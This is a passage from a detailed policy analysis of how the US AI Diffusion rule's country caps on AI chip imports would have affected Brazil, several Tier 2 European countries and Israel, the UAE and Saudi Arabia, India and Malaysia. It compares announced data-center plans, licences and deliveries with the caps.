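Developers often announce a site's eventual size, which may be many years and several rounds of financing away, but only what opened by the end of 2027 mattered for the caps. Even specialists can do little more than guess at the dates. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* labels the date for a planned campus in Abu Dhabi "a rough guess" and its computing power "a very very rough guess".

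Developers can also move planned data centers between countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its total value. In its model, the United States ranked first or second for competitiveness but fell to fifth with a year's delay. A developer that loses a year waiting for permits or a grid connection therefore has good reason to build elsewhere. As a result, analysts who add up announcements across countries may count the same demand more than once.

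Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, warns that its database could overstate future capacity, because some announced data centers may never open, or understate it, because some plans are not yet public. It predicts that multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe are more likely to fail.

### Brazil

The largest gap between announced capacity and likely demand was in Brazil. The developer Scala Data Centers proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" costing more than $90 billion. CSIS and SemiAnalysis both took the proposal more seriously than its size might suggest, because the site was next to an idle 3-gigawatt substation and near wind and hydroelectric power. Scala also planned to expand its São Paulo campus beyond 350 megawatts.

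The AI City would have needed 190 times Brazil's cap if filled with GB300s. Even national validated status would not have covered it, because the project would have taken the full 2027 allowances of about 30 companies. It would have held about 9.5 million H100-equivalents, more than half the world total of 17.1 million reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

That makes it very unlikely that anyone would have filled the site by 2027, with or without a cap. The first 100 megawatts are a more useful test. Filling them with GB300s would have taken four times the standard cap, or twice the doubled one. A large American company could have gone ahead within its 7% limit, but a Brazilian cloud company without validated status could not have.

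CSIS concluded that the restrictions would significantly undercut the project. Patel and colleagues were less sure. They expected American cloud companies to lose some interest in large foreign sites, but thought governments would negotiate with Washington to reassure the companies. They named Brazil's political instability as a separate obstacle. They also attributed most of Brazil's data-center growth to American cloud companies, so less of the country's demand would have counted against the cap. The cap could well have stopped a large, locally owned AI cluster in Brazil, but there is less reason to think it would have stopped the AI City, which first needed an investor and a tenant.

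By 2026, Europe 2031 listed two projects in Brazil, of 1.5 and 1 gigawatts. These are still far above the cap, but they have only been announced.

### Poland, Switzerland and Israel

These three countries complained about their place in Tier 2, but there is little sign that they were about to reach their caps. Poland had spare electricity and, according to Europe 2031, old industrial areas whose large grid connections could serve AI data centers. The same forecast puts all of Europe's AI capacity at about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. Buyers in Poland without validated status would have needed the equivalent of about 1.3% of that capacity to fill the country's cap with GB300s, or 3.5% with H100s. One ambitious local company could have filled the cap, but a few universities and banks probably would not have.

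Other EU members may have had more reason to worry about caps in the longer run. Europe 2031 forecasts a gigawatt-scale site in Portugal and one of more than 500 megawatts in Romania by 2031. Both countries were in Tier 2. Much of this capacity might have come too late for the 2025–2027 caps, but it would have mattered if BIS had set similar limits for later years.

Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, opened in 2024 with just over 10,000 Nvidia processors in the same class as the H100. A second machine of that size would have used about a fifth of the Swiss cap, and Alps itself would not have counted because it predated 2025. Swiss companies also do much of their AI business abroad. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain but find only one on Swiss territory. An estimate of chip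 demand inside Switzerland misses part of the burden on such companies. Patel and colleagues noted that a Tier 2 company would need national validated status to install large numbers of chips even in a Tier 1 country, so a Swiss company could have faced limits in Germany while the Swiss cap was almost unused.

Whether Israel reached its cap would have depended largely on American companies, because Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have large research operations there and chips they installed under validated status would not have counted. Israel's own companies and government would have had to fill about 183 racks with GB300s to reach the cap. A single national AI project could have done that, but neither CSIS nor Patel and colleagues singled out Israel as a country whose data-center plans were at risk.

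### Countries far below the cap

Filling a cap would cost about $1 billion, which makes a binding cap implausible for most of the roughly 150 capped countries. In the Solomon Islands, that sum would be most of a year's economic output.

Later data on where chips went support this for the first year or so. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If these shares apply to Stanford HAI's world total, all other countries, including rich allies such as Japan and Germany, had about 3.1 million H100-equivalents between them. That is less than half of the 7.5 million that the caps alone would have allowed 150 Tier 2 countries to import.

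This comparison becomes less reassuring toward 2027. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate for two years, it would reach about 107 million H100-equivalents. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article on Epoch's data, that the American share of new capacity was 78% in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that share and China's 10% would leave the rest of the world with nearly 13 million at the end of 2027, well above the sum of the caps. Much of it would be in Tier 1 countries or belong to American companies, so most small countries would still have had room under their caps. But medium-sized countries that looked safe in 2025 might have come close to their limits.

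Because BIS never enforced the caps, actual imports are a better guide to what buyers wanted than any forecast from early 2025, except in countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where earlier licence requirements held purchases back. Epoch's estimates rely on customs records, which show where chips arrived but not who owns them, so they don't show how much of a country's imports would have counted against its cap. Chips also sometimes leave the country that imported them. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some of a country's apparent demand may therefore have come from China.

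## The Gulf states against their caps

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would almost certainly have reached their country caps. In November 2025, the US authorized one company in each country to buy about 2.7 times the computing power that the cap would have allowed the whole country through 2027. Validated status would have given those companies a higher limit, but the Emirati company G42 reportedly expected to need more than that limit allowed.

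### Easier access up to a limit

The licence requirement for AI chips, which covered both countries, took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). It applied to the UAE because the UAE was in Country Group D:4, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes. BIS uses that group for destinations that raise missile technology concerns.

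The Diffusion rule would have made purchases easier for most Gulf buyers, since they could have placed small orders without a licence and expected approval for larger ones that fit under the cap. CSIS counted Middle Eastern buyers among the few in Tier 2 who might gain from the rule. It thought the UAE was well placed to get validated status for its companies because the country had already been through the Microsoft–G42 negotiations and had a memorandum of understanding with the United States.

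The rule could have left the largest buyers worse off. The 2023 controls made them wait for licences but set no limit on the total number of chips. If Washington was satisfied after months of talks, it could license 100,000 chips for G42. Under the Diffusion rule, it would have refused ordinary licences once a country reached its cap. Whether the rule eased or tightened the Gulf states' access therefore depended on how many chips they wanted.

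### Plans in early 2025

The Gulf's confirmed projects were modest when the rule came out. CSIS reported that Khazna, G42's data center business, planned 406 megawatts across 13 campuses, including a 100-megawatt flagship at Ajman. In the longer term, G42 and Khazna had a pipeline of 5 gigawatts across the Middle East, and Google was considering 3 gigawatts near King Salman Energy Park in Saudi Arabia. Builders had not started earthworks on most of the gigawatt-scale projects, many of which would have opened well after 2027.

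The table counts every 25 megawatts of planned capacity as one cap, since a full cap of GB300s would draw that much power. This treats all of the capacity as power for AI chips, which overstates the figure for Khazna.

| Plan | Standard caps | Doubled caps | 2027 allowances for one national validated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khazna's Ajman campus, 100 MW | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| All 13 Khazna campuses, 406 MW | 16 | 8 | 2.5 |
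| G42 and Khazna pipeline, 5 GW | 200 | 100 | 31 |
| Google's Saudi pipeline, 3 GW | 120 | 60 | 19 |

GB300s using only a tenth of Khazna's 406 megawatts would have exceeded the standard cap by about 60%, but stayed under a doubled cap. Some of those chips would have belonged to American tenants and would not have counted toward the cap.

With universal validated status, Google would have faced the 7% limit instead of the Saudi cap. Three gigawatts of GB300s equal about 6 million H100-equivalents. To stay within 7%, Google would have needed about 86 million worldwide, five times the world total in Stanford HAI's count. A site of that size could not have been built before 2028 under any of the rule's routes, and probably not without the rule either.

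### The agreements of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, the day exporters would have had to start complying with the Diffusion rule, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt phase, and American companies would help operate it. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion and closer checks on customers. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

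The number of chips in the deal comes from unnamed sources. In Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, two of them said a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 to at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. G42 would receive a fifth of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would receive the rest. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* called this a guaranteed quota, which is more definite than what the sources described.

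If all the chips were GB300s, 500,000 a year would total 30 billion TPP, or 38 times the country cap. G42's share alone would be 6 billion TPP, or 7.6 times the cap. If they were all B200s, the total would be about 25 times the cap and G42's share about 5 times.

Over three years, G42 could have bought 300,000 GB300s, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. This total is within the range of 1 to 1.5 million in Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025). It is 23 times the standard cap and more than three times what a national validated company could have held in 2027. On these numbers, the Diffusion rule would have limited G42's purchases even if BIS had given it validated status immediately.

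A different limit would have applied to the American companies' share. Their 1.2 million GB300s would equal about 4.5 million H100s, so the companies would have needed a combined total of about 65 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within 7%. They might have reached that by late 2027 if the world's stock of chips had kept growing at its recent rate, but not in 2025 or 2026.

In exchange for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). By bargaining directly, it reportedly got many times more chips than a doubled cap would have allowed, so it had little reason to prefer the old system.

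Saudi Arabia made a broader $600 billion agreement with the United States in the same week. Its main AI buyer is Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. On 19 November 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). If all of them were GB300s, they would total 36 billion TPP, or 46 times the country cap.

Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia for his company xAI, in partnership with Humain. Filled with GB300s, it would hold about a million H100-equivalents, or 20 times the country cap. Humain would have needed three times the 2027 allowance of a national validated company to own them all. If xAI had owned them under universal status, it would have needed about 14 million H100-equivalents worldwide, roughly 13 times the estimated size of Colossus 2. The Diffusion rule would have forced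 the partners to build a much smaller site or divide it among several owners.

### The approvals of November 2025

BIS kept enforcing the 2023 licence requirement after it dropped the Diffusion rule, so G42 and Humain still had to wait for approval. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department announced that the companies could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The wording is slightly unclear about whether the companies had to share that number, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports 35,000 for each. The approvals came within hours of Humain's announcement, and Humain's approval covered about 6% of the chips it wanted.

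The conversion for each company is:

35,000 chips × 60,000 TPP = 2.1 billion TPP

2.1 billion ÷ 790 million = 2.66 country caps

The same number of chips is 1.33 times a doubled cap. (If the department had meant full GB300 modules, with two AI processors each, each company's total would be 5.3 caps. The word "chips" suggests it was counting single processors.)

This is the best evidence that the caps would have been binding in the Gulf. Under the standard cap, BIS would have licensed no more than about 13,170 of G42's GB300s. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment firm, and other Emirati buyers without validated status could then have received only small orders until 2028.

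With validated status, G42 and Humain could each have received all 35,000 chips from April 2026, when the allowance for a national validated company would have risen above 2.1 billion TPP. Since suppliers need time to deliver that many chips, the cap might have delayed the order only briefly. But both companies would first have had to meet BIS's security conditions and pass its review.

TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, describes other licences for the UAE under the May agreement, covering Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars. Filling a cap with GB300s costs roughly $1 billion, so these chips would have filled several more caps. But if the buyers were American cloud companies, validated status would have exempted their chips from the UAE's cap.

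These licences are a better measure of demand than the announcements, though not an exact one. Washington may have approved fewer chips than the companies were ready to buy, and a licence does not oblige a company to buy anything.

### Announced, licensed, delivered and running

Far fewer chips were running in late 2026 than had been announced. The table counts every chip as a GB300 to make the rows comparable. Some rows may overlap, because G42's licensed chips may also be part of Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase.

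| Plan or approval | Stage in late 2026 | Chips | TPP (billions) | Standard caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, 2025–2027 | Reported | 1,500,000 | 90 | 114 |
| G42's share of it | Reported | 300,000 | 18 | 23 |
| Humain's purchase plan | Announced | 600,000 | 36 | 46 |
| G42's November 2025 approval | Licensed | 35,000 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Humain's November 2025 approval | Licensed | 35,000 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
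| Humain's new Nvidia program | Due to start in late 2026 | 27,000 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Nearing completion, no chips running | 100,000 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI and other partners. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put the site's operating computing power at zero. It projected that the first two buildings would open in December with 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents, and that the full gigawatt would be running by January 2028. Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed, so 253,000 H100s equal about 100,000 GB300s, which is as many chips as G42 could reportedly import in a year.

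The December date is uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image was a year old and showed the two buildings only partly built. A similar data center in Ajman, apparently the flagship campus that CSIS had described, was more than a year late. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the year for the first 200 megawatts.

If G42 owned all the chips in those two buildings, as Epoch thinks likely, even validated status would not have allowed it that many. Its allowance at the end of 2026 would have covered about 71,000 GB300s, and its allowance for 2027 about 84,000. The 35,000 chips that the US government approved in November 2025 would need only about 70 of the 200 megawatts.

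War has added to the uncertainty. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported in September that sources had told Reuters the UAE would probably spread the rest of the 5-gigawatt project across several sites and might put some of it underground. The sources expected the first phase to go ahead with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

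In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Nvidia announced a program in October 2026 to install about 27,000 chips and develop up to 84 megawatts. Hancock reports that the program would start before the end of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. The chips would total about two caps if they are GB300s, or 4.8 caps (3.8 billion TPP) if they are Rubins. The announced power works out to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, well above what a GB300 needs, so the program may use a newer model, or the figure may include cooling.

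According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of the 84 megawatts will serve an unnamed American customer. Under the Diffusion rule, all of the chips would have counted against the country cap if Humain owned them without validated status. If the customer had installed its own chips under universal status, only Humain's remaining 11,000 or so would have counted. That is less than one cap if the chips are GB300s and about two caps if they are Rubins.

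Deliveries are the hardest stage to follow because companies announce purchases and governments announce approvals, but neither usually reports when the chips arrive. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*, from August 2026, suggests that chips are reaching other Emirati buyers. If the chips are GB300s, 16,000 of them would equal 1.2 times the country cap. But Aleria's expansion also includes a data center in the United States, so some of the chips may not be in the UAE.

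The caps would have constrained both countries despite the slow construction. BIS planned to count chips when it licensed them, so both countries would have used up their caps in November 2025, a year or more before most of the chips were running. The caps would then have blocked further licences during construction, when developers were ordering chips and looking for tenants.

### The July 2026 rule

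On 10 July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to certain recipients in the UAE. The rule, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, lists three kinds of recipient:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify unless BIS lists them separately.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, a cloud company. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again.
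- Eight American firms and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

BIS also moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, which otherwise consists mostly of close allies. This opened licence exceptions for military equipment, satellites and other goods, but it did not let every buyer in the country import AI chips without a licence. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) stresses that every end user must be on the list. G42 therefore cannot import chips without a licence and pass them on to a bank that BIS has not approved.

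Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. MGX is not on the list, but BIS said it would "favorably review" licence applications for chips going to the firm. Saudi Arabia got no such list, so Humain still needs licences.

BIS gave mostly strategic reasons for the change. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the UAE's support in the war with Iran and the country's commitment to preventing misuse of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed that it would match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investments in the United States.

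### Named buyers instead of a national total

Unlike a country cap, the UAE list names the recipients and sets no limit on how many chips they can import. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes the list as a departure from BIS's usual practice of trusting A:5 countries as a whole. It suggests that BIS named recipients to make up for the UAE's absence from all four main international export control regimes.

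The list resembles the Diffusion rule's validated status, but it has no allowances and does not itself impose reporting or inspection duties for AI chips. Companies may have accepted such duties under the May 2025 framework or earlier licences. Latham & Watkins notes that the rule governing the list does not specify what an applicant should submit.

The difference matters most for training powerful models. The 35,000 GB300s that the US licensed for G42 could reach the Diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in 33 days, while a full cap's worth of chips would take 88 days. Since July 2026, G42 has also been free to buy more. The new rule relies on G42 being trustworthy or becoming American, rather than on keeping such a company behind the frontier.

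Smaller Emirati buyers have less to gain from the new arrangement. A private hospital that wants 3,000 H100s now needs a licence or a place on the list, and has no published quantity to count on. It might have preferred the Diffusion rule, at least until a larger buyer used up the cap.

Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* advises exporters to check whether their customer qualifies. That is easier than predicting how much of a national cap will be left when a licence application reaches BIS. Listing companies also ends the competition between large and small buyers for the same allocation, because one listed company's purchases do not reduce what another can buy.

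### Security objections and replies

Critics of the Gulf deals mainly worried that China would benefit. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that licences for companies like G42 had been contentious inside the US government, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told her that the July rule removed the opportunity for that debate within the administration. Under the licensing system, officials could raise the concern with each new application.

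BIS replied in the rule that the UAE has become a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and that a BIS export control officer stationed there works with local authorities against illicit procurement. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security. The November 2025 approvals also came with security and reporting requirements.

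These safeguards are more convincing against smuggling than against renting. A few large, well-known sites are easier to inspect than thousands of small buyers, and G42 would risk its access to Nvidia's chips if some went missing. But a Chinese company could use a chip without moving it. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an Italian analysis of the rule, cites critics who warned that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. The UAE had promised closer checks on customers, and the July rule requires every end user to be on the list, but it does not specify whether someone who rents computing power counts as one. A country cap would not have stopped such renting either.

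Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, also objected to the Trump family's business ties. She said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. MGX had also used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Warren wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. Her objection concerns how Washington chose the companies, so better security at data centers does not answer it. A uniform cap left officials less room for favouritism in setting a country's total, although they would still have decided who got validated status.

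## India and Southeast Asia against their caps

India and Malaysia would probably have filled their caps before the end of 2027. India's cap would mainly have limited Indian companies and the Indian government, which wanted the country to have its own computing power. Malaysia had even more capacity on the way, but much of it was for American or Chinese tenants, and other parts of the diffusion rule would have stopped them before the cap did. It is less clear whether Singapore and Indonesia would have filled their caps.

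The table compares the caps with plans that CSIS described in early 2025, counting every 25 megawatts as one cap's worth of GB300s. The last column shows how much of the planned capacity would have filled the standard cap if it had belonged to buyers without validated status.

| Country | Plans in early 2025 | Standard caps | Doubled caps | Share needed to fill the standard cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
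| India | About 3 GW | 120 | 60 | 0.8% |
| Malaysia | About 3.5 GW by 2027 | 140 | 70 | 0.7% |
| Singapore | 380 MW of new capacity | 15 | 8 | 6.6% |
| Indonesia | One campus of up to 500 MW | 20 | 10 | 5% |

These are gross figures. They treat all of the capacity as power for AI chips and ignore the exempt routes.

### India's plans and who would have owned the chips

India's 3 gigawatts did not include its most ambitious proposal, a separate 3-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar, in the state of Gujarat. Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, had announced the $20–30 billion project. CSIS expected it to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, and wrote that it would be the largest data center in the world. Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission* described Reliance's plan with Nvidia as 1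 gigawatt and warned that the rule might hurt both this project and another by Nvidia and the Tata Group.

Even the smaller version of Reliance's Jamnagar data center would have needed 40 times as many GB300s as India's country cap allowed. As a national validated end user, Reliance could have installed about 160 megawatts of them by 2027. An American company would have had to own the rest.

American ownership was common in India's data centers, which gave the country some protection from the cap. Patel and colleagues thought American cloud companies were driving much of the growth in Indian data centers. The property firm JLL has since estimated that global cloud companies will build 1.4 gigawatts for themselves by 2029, nearly 30% of India's new capacity (Prokerala, *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029*, 2026). The share outside the cap would have been larger,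 because these companies also install their own chips in space rented from Indian landlords.

If American companies had owned the computers in 80% of the 3 gigawatts, and half of the rest had been for ordinary servers, Indian owners would still have had 300 megawatts for AI chips, enough to power 12 times as many as the cap allowed. The cap's effect would have depended on how many of those owners got validated status.

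Shah, in *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*, named six Indian companies that were building large data centers: Tata Communications, Larsen & Toubro, E2E Networks, Yotta, CtrlS and Jio. He wrote that together they faced a limit of 100,000 chips a year, rising to 320,000 in 2027. Those were actually cumulative limits for each validated company. If all six had qualified, they could have held 1.92 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If none had qualified, they would have shared the country cap of 49,900 with every other Indian buyer, and could have bought another 30,600 between them over three years under the low-volume exception.

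In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, Indian analysts Sahu and Rao (2025) called national validated status the "cornerstone" of India's access to chips and urged the government to seek it for strategic projects. They thought it implausible that the US would approve any Indian company without assurances from the Indian government. They also expected the American security standards to strain smaller data center operators, and the requirement to cut ties with Chinese suppliers to cause problems for companies with partnerships in other industries.

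### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government's plans looked small compared with the cap. Its main program, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) and began with a target of 10,000 AI chips (GPUs). Mathew (2025), in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, gave this as the reason the cap would not affect India. If all 10,000 had been H100s, they would have used a fifth of the cap. Sahu and Rao gave a range of 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs, or up to 36% of the cap.

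IDSA was more worried. It wrote that the rule presented "substantial challenges" for India's ambitions and cited the same 10,000-GPU target, although it also found that most Tier 2 countries needed less computing power than the rule allowed. The target does little to justify the worry, because even on IDSA's reading of the formula, which halves the cap to about 24,950 H100s, India could have bought all 10,000 GPUs and had more than half of its cap left.

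The Mission then exceeded its target, securing roughly 38,000 GPUs by February 2026, according to Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026). Kotak Neo's *India–US Plan To Ramp Up GPU And Data Centre Infrastructure Trade* reports that the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said India would add another 20,000. If they were all H100s, the first 38,000 would equal 76% of the cap, and the full 58,000 would be 16% above it.

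The Mission alone might still not have filled the cap, because some of its chips may date from before 2025 or be too slow to count. The government could also have spread its orders among suppliers. Ten unrelated companies, each using the low-volume exception in full for two years, could have imported about 34,000 H100s that didn't count towards the cap. But if the government had relied on ordinary licences for all 38,000 chips, only about 12,000 H100s would have been left for all other unvalidated buyers in India until 2028.

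### The talks with Washington

Three days after the rule's release, an Indian official said that the commerce and IT ministries were assessing its effect on the country's AI program (Financial Express, *Govt looking at impact of US curbs on AI chip export*, 2025). The following week, Das (2025) described Indian policymakers and AI companies as worried and expected India to rely on diplomacy in the short term (*Meity considers options as Trump's Stargate, Biden's chip order spur fears*). Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission, told Grover that India was negotiating with the United States (*In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*).

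Prime Minister Narendra Modi met President Trump in Washington on 13 February 2025. In their *India - U.S. Joint Statement* (narendramodi.in, 2025), they launched a technology partnership called TRUST, promised a plan by the end of the year for building large amounts of American AI infrastructure in India, and said that their governments would "redouble efforts to address export controls". The statement committed Washington to helping India build the kind of data centers that the Diffusion rule restricted, but it did not mention the rule or offer India more chips.

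Indian participants made this argument on 10 April at a meeting that the research centre Carnegie India held for officials, companies and experts from both countries. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that the predominant view in India was that the rule would hamper two of the partnership's main goals, American investment in Indian data centers and the development of AI models in India. The participants generally agreed that Washington should revise the rule, though Chaudhuri and Mohanty still considered its aims sound.

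An executive from an American chip company told the meeting that India would soon exceed its cap, because Indian demand for newer chips was growing and the cap would cover only about 17,000 of them. That figure is reasonable, since the cap allowed 19,750 B200s or 13,170 GB300s. The executive also pointed to the 7% limit on American cloud companies. This limit was an obstacle for companies that already had many data centers in India, but it was no reason to expect India to reach its country cap.

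The meeting's main recommendation was to base each country's cap on its population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States. India had the most to gain from including population. Its cap allowed one H100 for every 29,000 inhabitants, compared with one for every 120 in Singapore. BIS designed the caps to limit how large a cluster an unvetted buyer could build, so it had no security reason to give bigger countries more chips. But in a more populous country, more hospitals, banks and universities have to share the same total, and the White House had said the caps would serve those customers.

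India was considering another round of talks after US Vice President JD Vance visited in April, according to The Mainstream's *India is exploring talks with the US to ease the Biden-era cap*. The article gave the limit as 50,000 GPUs a year, three times India's actual cap. The Commerce Department dropped the rule a few weeks later, before the two governments announced any increase. In *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, the Takshashila Institution welcomed the repeal as good for the country's strategic autonomy.

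Shah had argued in January that India did not need to worry much, because its growth depends on exporting services such as software, and its foreign clients mostly run their own data centers. Indian companies could also rent computing power abroad, use the low-volume exception or run their models on Nvidia's H20s. This is a good argument that the cap would have done little damage to the Indian economy. But it does not show that the cap would have allowed enough chips for every Indian buyer, or address the needs of a government that wants to train Indian models on computers in India. Shah thought that ambition exaggerated and wanted the country to prioritize prosperity over national pride.

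### What India bought and built

Business Today reported in February 2026 that Indian buyers faced no US restrictions on advanced AI chips, so their purchases are a fair guide to how many they would have wanted under the cap. In the same article, Sunil Gupta, the head of Yotta, estimated that India was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year, worth about $2 billion.

The price works out to $80,000–100,000 per chip, which suggests that many of these were new models. According to Kotak Neo, an H100 server with eight chips cost about $325,000 in India after import duties, or $41,000 per chip. Patel and colleagues' estimate of $1 billion for 13,000 GB300s comes to about $77,000 each, much closer to the $80,000–100,000 range.

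| Type of chip | Caps used in one year | Caps used in three years |
|---|---|---|
| All H100s | 0.4–0.5 | 1.2–1.5 |
| All GB300s | 1.5–1.9 | 4.6–5.7 |

India's total imports would therefore have exceeded the cap over three years with either chip. But if half of the chips went to American cloud companies and other exempt buyers, the rest would have used 60–75% of the cap over those years as H100s, or more than twice the cap as GB300s. Gupta sells computing power and wants India to import far more chips, so he has an interest in drawing attention to demand, but his estimate is still modest compared with the plans companies have announced.

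Construction has been slower than those plans suggested. An official factsheet put India's installed data-center capacity at 1.57 gigawatts in August 2026, up from about 375 megawatts in 2020, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). JLL counted 85 megawatts of new capacity in the first half of 2026, mainly in Mumbai and Chennai. At that rate, India would have about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2027. But 85 megawatts is enough to power more than three times the number of GB300s the cap would have allowed, so India would still have exceeded its cap if much of the new space was for AI.

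The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that India had 275 megawatts of AI data centre capacity in 2025 and will have 6,546 megawatts in 2030, according to IANS's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026). At a constant annual growth rate, India would have just under 1,000 megawatts in 2027. Buyers without validated status could have filled the standard cap by putting GB300s in 3.6% of the capacity added between 2025 and 2027, or the doubled cap by putting them in 7%. Growth may be slower at first and faster later, but these shares are small enough that Indian companies could have reached either cap even with half the growth.

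On this evidence, India would probably have filled its standard cap in 2026 or 2027. It might have avoided this if Reliance, Yotta and the other large Indian companies had qualified for validated status quickly. A doubled cap would probably have covered the government's program and a moderate number of private buyers, but not a large AI campus built by an Indian company without validated status.

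The biggest projects have moved toward American partners. Reliance and Meta agreed in June 2026 to develop 168 megawatts at Jamnagar, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RIL, Meta Partner to Develop 168 MW AI Enabled Data Centre* (2026). That is 6% of the 3 gigawatts Ambani had announced and close to the 160 megawatts of GB300s that Reliance could have owned as a validated company in 2027. The rule might therefore have allowed a project of this size even if Meta had owned none of the chips. If Meta had owned them all under universal status, India's cap would not have applied.

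Google and the Indian developer AdaniConneX plan a gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam, with an investment of $15 billion over five years (Business Today, *From Mumbai to Jamnagar*, 2026). A gigawatt of GB300s would have the computing power of about 2 million H100s. If Google owned all of these chips, it would need 28.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within its 7% limit. The chip executive was therefore right that this limit could restrict American investment in India, although much of the campus may open after 2027.

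Indian officials have continued to ask for secure access to technology. An interim trade deal in February 2026 included a promise to increase trade in GPUs, but analysts told Business Today that it was a signal to investors rather than a binding commitment. South Asian Herald reported that India called for more resilient and diversified technology supply chains in talks with the United States in June.

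### Malaysia's data-center boom

Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data-center capacity in 2023. CSIS projected about 3.5 gigawatts for 2027 and expected the country to rank third in the world by 2026, after the United States and China. Nearly half of the 2027 total was for advanced Nvidia chips, in buildings that could supply up to 130 kilowatts to a single rack. Patel and colleagues compared the roughly 3 gigawatts under construction to Meta's entire worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. They thought AI was the only plausible use for so much capacity in one place.

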